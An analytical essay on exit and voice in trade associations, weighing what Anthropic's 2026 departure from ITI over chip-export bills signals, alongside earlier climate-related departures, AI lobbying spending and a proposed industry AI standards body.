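A company that disagrees with its association can argue from inside or leave. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses to a disappointing organisation voice and exit in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Managers notice an exit because they lose income, but they may have to guess the reason. A member who stays and complains can tell them exactly what is wrong, but they can ignore the complaint unless they fear that the member will leave.

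Hirschman also argued that exit can weaken voice. Nigeria's state railway performed badly for years even though lorries competed with it for freight. He thought the competition had made the railway worse because the customers most likely to complain had switched to the roads, and the railway could survive on public money without them. An association could have a similar problem if the members who care most about an issue leave first.

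An exit can also inform lawmakers, customers and employees about the company that leaves. How much they can learn depends on what leaving costs.

### When leaving is informative

Suppose a company gains 2 from favourable publicity if it leaves an association over a policy. A sincere company, meaning one that cares about the policy, gains 3 more, because it stops paying for lobbying against what it wants and may weaken the campaign. Any company that leaves loses 4 in services, contacts and influence, after subtracting the dues it saves.

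A sincere company gains 2 + 3 − 4 = 1 by leaving, so it leaves. A company that wants only the publicity would get 2 − 4 = −2, so it stays. Observers can therefore conclude that a company that leaves is sincere. If leaving cost only 1, both companies would leave, and observers could not tell them apart.

| Cost of leaving | Company that wants only publicity | Sincere company | What an exit reveals |
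|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gains 1 and leaves | Gains 4 and leaves | Nothing |
| 4 | Would lose 2 and stays | Gains 1 and leaves | The company is sincere |
| 6 | Would lose 4 and stays | Would lose 1 and stays | Nobody leaves |

With these numbers, an exit is informative only if it costs more than 2 and less than 5. In the last row, observers also learn nothing when a company stays, because even a sincere company would stay.

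The example assumes that publicity is worth 2 whatever observers believe. In practice, sceptical observers would give a company less credit. Suppose that leaving costs 1, that 3 of 12 companies are sincere, and that publicity is worth 2 multiplied by the chance that a departing company is sincere. The three sincere companies leave. If three of the other nine also leave, the chance that a departing company is sincere is one half. Publicity is then worth 1, which just covers the cost, so the remaining six would gain nothing by leaving. A cheap exit therefore raises the chance that a company is sincere from 25% to 50%, but anyone who assumed that a departing company was sincere would be wrong half the time.

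"Sincere" here means only that the company values the policy. Its reasons may be moral, or it may expect the policy to hurt its competitors, and an exit looks the same in both cases.

### Earlier departures

The best-known departures were over climate policy. In 2009, several companies, including Apple, left the US Chamber of Commerce within two weeks, citing its comments on climate policy, according to Sustainable Views' *US companies remain with associations despite divergence on climate* (2024). The table compares these exits with three later ones. The American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers (AFPM) represents refiners, and the American Petroleum Institute (API) is the main US oil and gas association.

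| Departure | Stated reason | Outside pressure | What the association did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple and utilities including PG&E and Exelon, from the US Chamber (2009) | The Chamber's opposition to federal action on greenhouse gases | Environmental groups criticised the Chamber while Congress debated a climate bill | Went to court in 2010 against the federal finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public |
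| Google, from ALEC (2014) | Its chairman said ALEC was misleading people about climate change | Campaigners urged technology companies to leave | Denied the charge and in 2015 threatened to sue groups that repeated it |
| Shell, from AFPM (2019) | AFPM did not support the goal of the Paris climate agreement | Investors asked Shell to review its memberships | Replied that members cannot agree on everything; BP left the next year |
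| Total, from API (2021) | API's positions on methane, electric cars and carbon pricing, and its support for politicians who opposed the Paris agreement | Investors pressed European oil companies on climate lobbying | Endorsed carbon pricing two months later but opposed a fee on methane that year |

Only API moved noticeably towards the position of the company that had left, and Total's exit may have had little to do with it. President Biden took office five days after Total's announcement, and API then faced a government that wanted to regulate its members' emissions. An association facing such a government has good reason to propose a policy it can accept, whether or not a member has left.

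Some of the companies had commercial reasons to disagree with their associations. Exelon ran the country's largest fleet of nuclear plants, so a price on carbon would have raised its competitors' costs more than its own. Apple sold no energy and could do without the Chamber more easily than most companies, so its exit was a weaker signal.

Shell's exit was also limited, since it reviewed 19 associations and left only one, staying in API and others with which it found some disagreement. ExxonMobil similarly left the Independent Petroleum Association of America over climate policy in 2022, after a review that a shareholder resolution had forced it to carry out, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. The review covered 56 associations, which ExxonMobil estimated were the 5% of its memberships active on climate policy, which implies about 1,100 memberships in all. The association it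 left represents smaller producers, so ExxonMobil probably gave up little.

Most companies stay even when they disagree, because they value an association's work on other subjects. Sustainable Views gives tax and data privacy as examples of such work at the Chamber. E&E News' *Climate strife divides US Chamber. Will departures follow?* counted at least 37 members that had expressed concerns about the Chamber's climate lobbying. Some of them, including Microsoft, were still members years later.

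A company that leaves an association can also set up a rival. Mars, Nestlé and Unilever left the Grocery Manufacturers Association to form the Sustainable Food Policy Alliance, according to World Resources Institute's *Attention Businesses*. Forming the new group is better evidence that they cared about policy than a press release, since they had to pay for the group and agree on what it would ask for.

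### Companies that leave quietly

There is little systematic evidence on departures. In one of the few attempts to collect it, the Climate Investigations Center monitored the member lists of coal lobbying groups and contacted more than 20 large companies whose names had disappeared, to confirm that they had left and ask why. Inside Climate News' *Coal Lobbying Groups Losing Members as Industry Tumbles* reported that only some replied. Most had left quietly, but a few companies had announced their exits. Volvo's construction equipment business, for example, left the National Mining Association during the Paris climate talks in December 2015 and criticised the association's climate lobbying.

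A company that leaves an association quietly cannot be doing it for publicity. It may object to the association's politics, or it may just want to save money, which was a plausible reason while the coal industry was shrinking. Companies that expect to gain from announcing their departure are more likely to announce it, so the famous cases are a biased sample of departures.

### How ITI helped Anthropic

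ITI opposed new chip controls long before Anthropic left. In a letter to congressional leaders, ITI (2025) argued on behalf of its 80 members that the Chip Security Act would let Chinese chipmakers advertise their products as "tracking-free". It asked Congress to study location checks before requiring them. ITI called itself "consensus-driven" in a footnote and added that the letter was "not the position of any one company".

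Anthropic was meanwhile lobbying for stricter controls. In February 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Senator Elizabeth Warren on the day she told reporters that she and Senator Jim Banks would introduce a bill to ban sales of certain AI chips to China (Axios, *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban*, 2026).

A few weeks later, the Pentagon moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and ITI defended the company. President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products within six months, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had told military suppliers to remove them. According to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon AI safeguards clash*, ITI's chief executive, Jason Oxman, argued in a March 4 letter to Hegseth that supply-chain risk designations were for genuine emergencies and typically for foreign adversaries. He wanted the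 Pentagon to settle contract disputes by negotiating or choosing another supplier, and to use an existing federal council to assess supply-chain risks.

Reuters called this the first significant support Anthropic had received from the technology industry. But ITI was also protecting its other members. Oxman warned that it would be complex for them to remove parts of the systems they supplied to the government. Two of those members, Amazon and Nvidia, were major backers of Anthropic.

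ITI and the three associations that joined its brief in the Washington appeals court also supported Anthropic in a federal trial court in northern California, as TechNet announced. Lee quoted their argument that the designation would let agencies "bypass governing statutes and regulations" on orders from the president or a cabinet secretary.

### Why Anthropic left

In June, ITI's senior vice president Mike Flynn told the Senate Banking Committee that a tracking mandate would make American chips look as if the US government controlled them (*Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*, 2026). He said the European Union was already worried about an American "kill switch" in its cloud services. He also argued that Congress should not write technical limits on exports into law for years at a time, because the Commerce Department could adjust them as technology changed.

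Anthropic was still a member of ITI, and Flynn cited its cybersecurity programme, Project Glasswing, as an example of ITI members' work. But Anthropic was already lobbying on the chip bills in its own name, so it and ITI were telling Congress opposite things about the Chip Security Act for months before the break.

ITI and Anthropic agreed on part of the problem. Flynn complained that companies in allied countries could sell chipmaking equipment to China that American companies could not, and he wanted the government to negotiate matching controls with allies. The MATCH Act has a similar aim. ITI may have opposed the bill because it also directs the government to impose controls on foreign companies if negotiation fails.

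By September, the three bills were close to becoming law as part of the annual defence bill, and ITI asked Congress to remove them. Its letter called the AI OVERWATCH Act's review period for chip exports "an eternity", though lawmakers had already cut it from two years to 18 months. Anthropic left ITI within about a week. ITI's spokesperson told Axios that there was a broad consensus against the bills and that members were "aligned" in believing the bills would undermine American technology.

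The timing of Anthropic's exit fits both sincere support for the bills and a wish for publicity. ITI's opposition could do the most damage when the bills were about to pass, so a company that cared about them had the strongest reason to leave then, and leaving then would also attract the most attention. But Axios broke the story and quoted only ITI, so Anthropic does not seem to have tried hard to publicise its departure.

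### What happened to the chip bills

The bills had strong support before Anthropic left. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the AI OVERWATCH Act 42–2 in January and the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that backed them. In July, *Tech* (2026), from the office of Senator Jim Banks, carried a news report that the Senate would include all three bills in a package of amendments to the defence bill. The main obstacle was the White House, which Semafor listed among the bills' opponents.

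The bills gained momentum in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. House Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both backed adding chip controls to the defence bill. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that the White House had worked with lawmakers on the text but had not endorsed it.

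People who spoke to Eastland said that the last senator whose approval the bills needed agreed on December 3 to include them in the final defence package, and that the bills had changed little (*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

| Bill | Version expected in the defence package |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and their equivalents to China for at least 18 months and limit Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad |
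| Chip Security Act | Would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Would have the US negotiate with allies on chipmaking equipment, then impose controls abroad; companies would need permission to service restricted machines, instead of facing a ban |

Congress had not yet passed the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so ITI's campaign seems to have failed. There is little reason to credit Anthropic's exit, because the Senate had already planned to include the bills before Anthropic left. The elections and the scandal more plausibly explain why the bills survived the final negotiations.

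A year earlier, Congress had dropped a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defence bill. It would have given American companies the first chance to buy AI chips before Nvidia and others sold them to China. ITI had opposed it, and Eastland attributes its removal to a lobbying effort that Nvidia led with White House support. In 2026 Nvidia had far less goodwill in Congress. Nvidia also weakened one of the industry's arguments against the Chip Security Act. It and other companies in an industry group had said chip tracking was untested and might not be feasible, but in the week of the agreement Nvidia announced it would require some overseas customers to use its own location-tracking software.

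### Conviction and commercial interest

Anthropic had publicly supported stricter chip controls for months, so its position was already known when it left the association. Leaving showed that it cared enough about the bills to give up its membership. The more valuable the membership was, the stronger this evidence is.

Anthropic lost useful lobbying support when it left ITI. In June, ITI was asking Congress for more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which assesses frontier models, and for action against foreign companies that copy American models by training on their answers. Anthropic would probably benefit from both. Leaving also risked annoying Nvidia, one of Anthropic's backers and an opponent of chip limits.

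Other factors reduced what Anthropic lost by leaving. Anthropic had its own lobbyists and could still benefit from whatever ITI won for the industry. ITI had already sent its letter to the Pentagon and filed its briefs. Other contractors also wanted limits on supply-chain designations, so ITI would have reason to keep arguing for them without Anthropic. Anthropic could therefore have lost more or less by leaving than it gained from the publicity, and whether the signal is informative depends on which was greater.

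That publicity may have been valuable. During the dispute with the Pentagon, some investors told Reuters that Amodei would alienate employees and consumers drawn to Anthropic by his stance if he appeared to give in. Few consumers follow chip export law as closely as a public fight with the Pentagon, but prospective employees might.

Anthropic also had commercial reasons to want the bills. They would hold back its Chinese competitors, and chips that Nvidia could not sell to China might go to American buyers instead, including the cloud companies that supply Anthropic.

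OpenAI would also gain from weaker Chinese competitors, yet Axios still listed it as an ITI member when Anthropic left. That commercial interest was therefore not enough by itself to make a frontier developer leave. This suggests that Anthropic cared more about the policy, but Anthropic may also have had less to lose. The administration had tried to drive it out of government work, while OpenAI had a classified contract with the Pentagon and may have been more reluctant to oppose Nvidia and the White House.

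Anthropic probably had reasons of both conviction and profit to leave, so its exit doesn't show which motivated it. Leaving over a rule that would clearly reduce its own profits would be much better evidence of conviction. Such a departure would also be more relevant to AI safety, since the chip bills restrict who can buy hardware and impose no safety duties on American developers.

### Whether departures make an association more uniform

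If the members most in favour of regulation leave, those who stay will agree more with each other. In the earlier example, an association's five members want regulation levels of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and pay 40%, 20%, 15%, 15% and 10% of the dues. A bill proposes a level of 6.

| Who remains | Majority, one vote each | Votes weighted by dues |
|---|---|---|
| All five | Support, 3 to 2 | Opposition, 60 to 40 |
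| All but the member that wants 8 | Tie, 2 to 2 | Opposition, 60 to 30 |
| Only the members that want 0, 2 and 4 | Opposition, 2 to 1 | Opposition, 60 to 15 |

If one supporter leaves, the association's members go from supporting a position to being tied, and if a second leaves, a majority opposes it, although nobody has changed their mind. Hirschman's railway had the same problem because its best critics had left. The second exit is also easier to justify than the first, because the first moves the association further from what the member that wants 6 prefers.

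Lost income can push an association the other way. In 2012, companies including Coca-Cola left ALEC during a controversy over its model bills on guns and voter identification, and ALEC closed the task force responsible for them. So many members were leaving at once that ALEC had reason to fear for its budget. A single departure is less threatening, and the US Chamber easily survived the loss of Apple.

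ITI had about 80 members, so Anthropic's exit probably had little effect on its budget. It probably didn't change ITI's position on chips either, since ITI had adopted that position over Anthropic's objections. The exit may have a larger effect on other issues, because ITI now has one fewer member likely to object if it opposes a bill in Congress like California's SB 53.

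## Whether a safety-focused developer can dissent credibly from inside

Anthropic could have stayed in ITI and kept lobbying for the chip bills in its own name, as it had for months before it left. A member that does this contradicts an association it helps fund, and outsiders have to work out why.

### Three explanations for the contradiction

The member may have argued for its position inside the association and lost. It may care so little about the issue that it published a statement but sent nobody to the committee meeting. Or it may benefit from the contradiction, because the association fights a rule that would cost the member money while the member keeps its reputation for supporting the rule.

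A large company can fit more than one of these descriptions. Its safety researchers may want a bill to pass, while the government-affairs staff who attend the meetings are relieved that the association opposes it.

Four kinds of evidence help to separate the explanations.

| Evidence | Lost the argument | Cares little | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Speaks while the outcome is open | Speaks when a reporter asks | Speaks once the outcome is clear |
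| What it names | The bill and the association | General goals | General goals |
| Money | Pays for its own campaign for the bill | Spends almost nothing on the issue | Pays mainly for the opposition |
| Conduct inside | Objected and asked for a vote | Did not attend | Kept quiet or helped write the letter |

Suppose lawmakers initially think the three explanations are equally likely. The middle columns below give the share of each kind of company that would take a given step, and the last column gives the chance that a company that takes that step had lost the argument.

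| Step | Lost the argument | Cares little | Benefits | Chance it lost the argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says it supports regulation in general | 90% | 80% | 90% | 35% |
| Names the bill and the association in a letter before the vote | 60% | 10% | 5% | 80% |
| Sends no such letter | 40% | 90% | 95% | 18% |

With these invented numbers, lawmakers learn almost nothing from general support for regulation. They learn a lot from the letter, but only while the bill's outcome is in doubt. If a bill is certain to fail, a company that wants it to fail can safely praise it. If half of such companies did so, the 80% would drop to 50%.

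On the chip bills, Anthropic does well on timing and money. It listed all three bills in its July lobbying report, before Congress had decided, and paid for that lobbying itself. Nobody outside ITI knows what Anthropic said in ITI's committees. OpenAI has not faced a comparable test, because it and its associations have not clearly taken opposite sides on any recorded bill.

### Five ways to object and stay

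| Option | Cost to the member | What lawmakers can see |
|---|---|---|
| Send a separate letter | Staff time and some goodwill | The member's position, and the disagreement if it names the association |
| Have the dissent recorded in the association's letter | A negotiation with staff who want to show unity | Which member disagrees, in the document they are reading |
| Withhold dues for one issue | Possible loss of services or committee places | Nothing, unless someone announces it |
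| Seek a board seat | An executive's time and often higher dues | The director's name in a later tax filing, but no votes |
| Ask the association to stay silent | A favour that others may want returned | Nothing |

A member can easily send a separate letter because it needs nobody's permission, and refusing to sign a joint letter is even easier. Curi notes that Anthropic was the only major company that did not directly sign an industry letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so this refusal did little harm to its business.

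A recorded dissent is more difficult to get, but readers are less likely to miss it. Some associations' court briefs already have a footnote naming members that took no part. ITI's 2025 letter on chips had a much weaker footnote, saying only that the letter was not the position of any one company. Every member could cite that sentence, including those that had asked for the letter.

Withholding dues works only if the association ends up with less money. Suppose its budget is $10 million, it spends $1 million fighting a bill, and a member that pays $500,000 insists that none of its dues go to that campaign. The association can agree and pay for the campaign from the other $9.5 million. If the member instead withholds 10% of its dues, the association loses $50,000, or 0.5% of its budget. A large member could cut the budget by more, but it would have to be ready to lose its place in the association.

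Board members see contentious positions before the association adopts them, so a company with a board seat may be able to soften one. But if the association adopts the position over the company's objections, the seat makes the company look more responsible for it. Unless there is some public record of its dissent, outsiders will reasonably count the company among the supporters.

An association's silence on a bill may be the most a lone dissenter can realistically get, since the other members have to give up a campaign but do not have to endorse anything. Silence also removes opposition lawmakers would otherwise hear. The dissenter gets no public credit, however, because outsiders cannot tell whether the association agreed to a request or had no interest in the bill. A company that wants credit for its sincerity therefore has a reason to choose a public letter, even when a private request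 would help the bill more.

Lawmakers can get some of this information themselves by asking an association's witness which members disagree with the testimony, then asking those members to confirm it. A refusal to answer would make claims of consensus less convincing, though it would not prove that anyone had dissented.

### Members that tried to change an association

The American Petroleum Institute (API) endorsed carbon pricing in March 2021. Several of its largest members, including ExxonMobil, Shell and BP, had already done so while remaining in API. Their arguments from within appear to have succeeded, but Total's exit from API and the change of government may also explain the endorsement.

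API's later lobbying matched its endorsement of a carbon price only in a narrow sense. It had presented the price as an alternative to regulation and had not backed a particular bill. When Congress seriously considered a fee on methane later that year, API opposed it. API could argue that a fee on one industry differs from an economy-wide price, but Congress was not about to impose the price API had endorsed. Congress enacted the methane fee in 2022, and in 2025 API welcomed the vote that cancelled the rule implementing it.

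ExxonMobil's support for a carbon tax is a warning about endorsements that carry no risk. In June 2021, Greenpeace's news site Unearthed published a secret recording in which an ExxonMobil lobbyist said that a carbon tax was unlikely to happen but that it gave the company a talking point. The chief executive said the remarks did not represent the company's position. If the lobbyist was right, neither ExxonMobil nor the American Petroleum Institute (API) risked anything by supporting the tax.

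In December 2017, the mining company BHP published its disagreements with the Minerals Council of Australia on climate and energy, asked the council to stop lobbying on those points, and said it would reconsider its membership if the council had not stopped within a year. The council adopted a policy closer to BHP's in 2018, and BHP stayed. BHP was one of the council's largest funders, and the council might have ignored a smaller member.

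BHP was less successful in 2020 with the Queensland Resources Council, which ran advertisements urging voters to put the Greens last. When the council would not withdraw them, BHP suspended its membership. Suspension is more visible than withholding part of the dues and easier to reverse than leaving.

### Paying for a separate campaign

A member can also pay another group to argue its side. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI regulation, and announced another $20 million in July (Reuters, *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group*, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that favours regulation (Baeza Garcia, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, 2026).

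Anthropic has clearly put far more money behind its stated support for regulation than behind the associations that have opposed some of it. It does not publish what it pays its associations. But if it paid TechNet and ITI $1 million a year each, as much as the Internet Association's largest members reportedly paid, the $40 million would cover 20 years of dues to both.

By late September, Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported that the group's network spent more than $63 million on the midterms and that 10 of its 17 candidates for Congress won. The winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53. The network also spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, the architect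 of New York's AI law, who lost his primary.

Its rival, Leading the Future, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Many of these candidates ran in safe seats, so the higher success rate is not evidence of greater influence.

A campaign group lets Anthropic avoid bargaining with chipmakers and retailers over every position, but Anthropic and the group can still disagree. In November, Public First Action set a goal for 2027 of passing federal AI laws that leave states free to make their own rules, according to *Anthropic готовит политическую кампанию против Big Tech перед выборами в США* (2026), a Russian report on the group's strategy memo. A month earlier, a leaked Anthropic draft of a federal bill would have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic told lawmakers that its preemption wording was "not precise enough"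 and that it would rewrite it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### A standards body for frontier developers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also been planning their own AI standards body. They were discussing it before Amodei published an essay on September 12 calling for developers to slow down and coordinate on safety, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later. AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* traced the idea to a July proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for an organisation that would test powerful models before release. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for American brokers, and expected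 industry to provide most of the funding.

The companies provisionally call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). They then decided to go ahead without the government and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. By December they had not announced a launch.

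The plan covers outside testing before release, rules for reporting safety incidents, and certification of auditors. Much else is unsettled, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. The working group has not agreed on whether the authority should test models itself or who can join. It does not expect to cover Meta or many developers of open models at first. The founders also have not explained how they would punish a member that broke the rules.

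Three companies that already agree can avoid a problem of broad associations, where the most reluctant members can block a position. But the authority would have no obvious power over companies outside it. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly questioned new AI rules before the White House plan stalled.

The federal alternative is weak. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that the government's testing centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and received only $10 million a year. A private authority could do useful tests that this centre cannot afford. It could also give trade associations an argument against binding laws, just as the California Chamber's coalition used developers' voluntary promises against SB 1047. A good way to tell what the three founders want the authority for would be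 to see whether they object to that argument.

### The cartel charge and the labs' reply

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI developer Cohere, accused the large American labs of forming a "cartel". In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to a few dominant companies writing them. He compared the plan to credit ratings, where American regulators gave three firms official status in 1975 without publishing criteria for others to qualify. The firms took payment from the companies whose bonds they graded, and later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis.

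Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law so that developers could discuss certain safety matters. *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that Gomez called this request a red flag. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers and regulators also questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest companies.

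The labs' closest reply was about the waiver. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that developers did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. His policy chief, Chris Lehane, also said the three companies could work together on safety without one, according to Business Today. If they are right, the labs are not asking for special treatment. But this doesn't address Gomez's main complaint, which is about who writes the standards.

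The charge is stronger against a joint slowdown than against shared tests. Competitors that agree to develop products more slowly may be limiting what customers can buy, while a published test that any developer can take need not limit anything. On September 18, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, also known as xAI) over the slowdown. They claim that the chief executives' public statements of support amounted to an illegal agreement (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The companies did not immediately respond. A court could find that the executives did not agree to anything by publicly endorsing an essay.

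Cohere has its own interest, since it competes with these labs and might have to meet standards they wrote. But it does not reject every joint commitment. In November it joined Anthropic, OpenAI and six governments in signing a declaration that included common technical standards, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google and Meta did not sign it.

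### The case for staying and the case against

A member can read a draft letter before Congress does, learn which companies want it and ask for changes. It also has allies in a crisis. ITI defended Anthropic against the Pentagon in March, and might have been slower to help a company that had quarrelled with it.

Membership may matter less than it seems for getting a trade association's support, because associations defend non-members when the precedent threatens their own members. On September 25, after Anthropic had left ITI, a federal appeals court ruled that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to label the company a supply-chain risk. CCIA, which Anthropic is not known to have joined, publicly objected to the ruling in *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (2026).

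However, a member's dues pay for lobbying against its stated policy. The sum is usually small. If a company pays $500,000 in dues and the association spends a tenth of its budget on a bill, the company contributes $50,000 to the campaign. Anthropic's own lobbying budget is far larger, so it could easily outspend its share of such a campaign.

Lending the association its name may be the more harmful part of a developer's membership. An association that speaks for 80 members sounds more representative than one that speaks for 79 after a public resignation. The developer can reduce this harm by having its dissent recorded, and it has less reason to stay if the association refuses.

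The main dispute is over how much influence a member company has. A company can reasonably justify its dues if it has changed one of its association's letters or kept the association quiet. If it has objected for a year without effect, it is paying mainly for information and services, and may struggle to persuade lawmakers that it is still pushing for change from inside.

### Commercial interest at each developer

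Every developer's position on AI policy could help its business.

| Developer | What it or its chief executive supports | Possible commercial benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chip controls and safety disclosure | Weaker Chinese competitors, and rules it largely follows already |
| OpenAI | National safety rules and limits on liability | One set of rules, and fewer lawsuits |
| Google | An industry-funded testing body | A say in tests that it can easily afford |
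| Meta | Few new rules | Lower costs and more freedom to release models |
| SpaceXAI | A slower pace for the industry | Time to catch up wherever it is behind |
| Cohere | Standards that the largest labs do not control | Less power for its competitors |

Campaign Legal Center treats Anthropic and OpenAI alike, as companies that spend money to elect candidates who will advance their preferred policies. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion article in The American Conservative, argues that regulation would help Anthropic because new companies could not afford to comply. This is plausible for rules that require expensive tests, but less so for SB 53, which puts its main duties on large developers.

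A company can benefit commercially from a position it sincerely holds, so positions that cost it money are better evidence of sincerity. Anthropic risked its government business when it refused the Pentagon's terms. Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, which would be costly if competitors did not. Isolation has not hurt Anthropic much commercially so far. *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as the odd one out in nearly every policy dispute and still the world's most valuable start-up.

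Anthropic's leaked draft bill is evidence against the credibility of its dissent. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Outside evaluators could certify themselves and take payment from the labs they checked, much like the rating firms in Gomez's comparison. According to Stanciuc, Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress.

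Anthropic had reasons beyond profit to want a court involved. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, a government order in June 2026 led Anthropic to disable two models for all users for 18 days, and the episode raised questions about the evidence behind the order. A court hearing could protect any developer from an arbitrary ban, but it would also protect Anthropic's revenue while the government tried to prove one of its models was dangerous.
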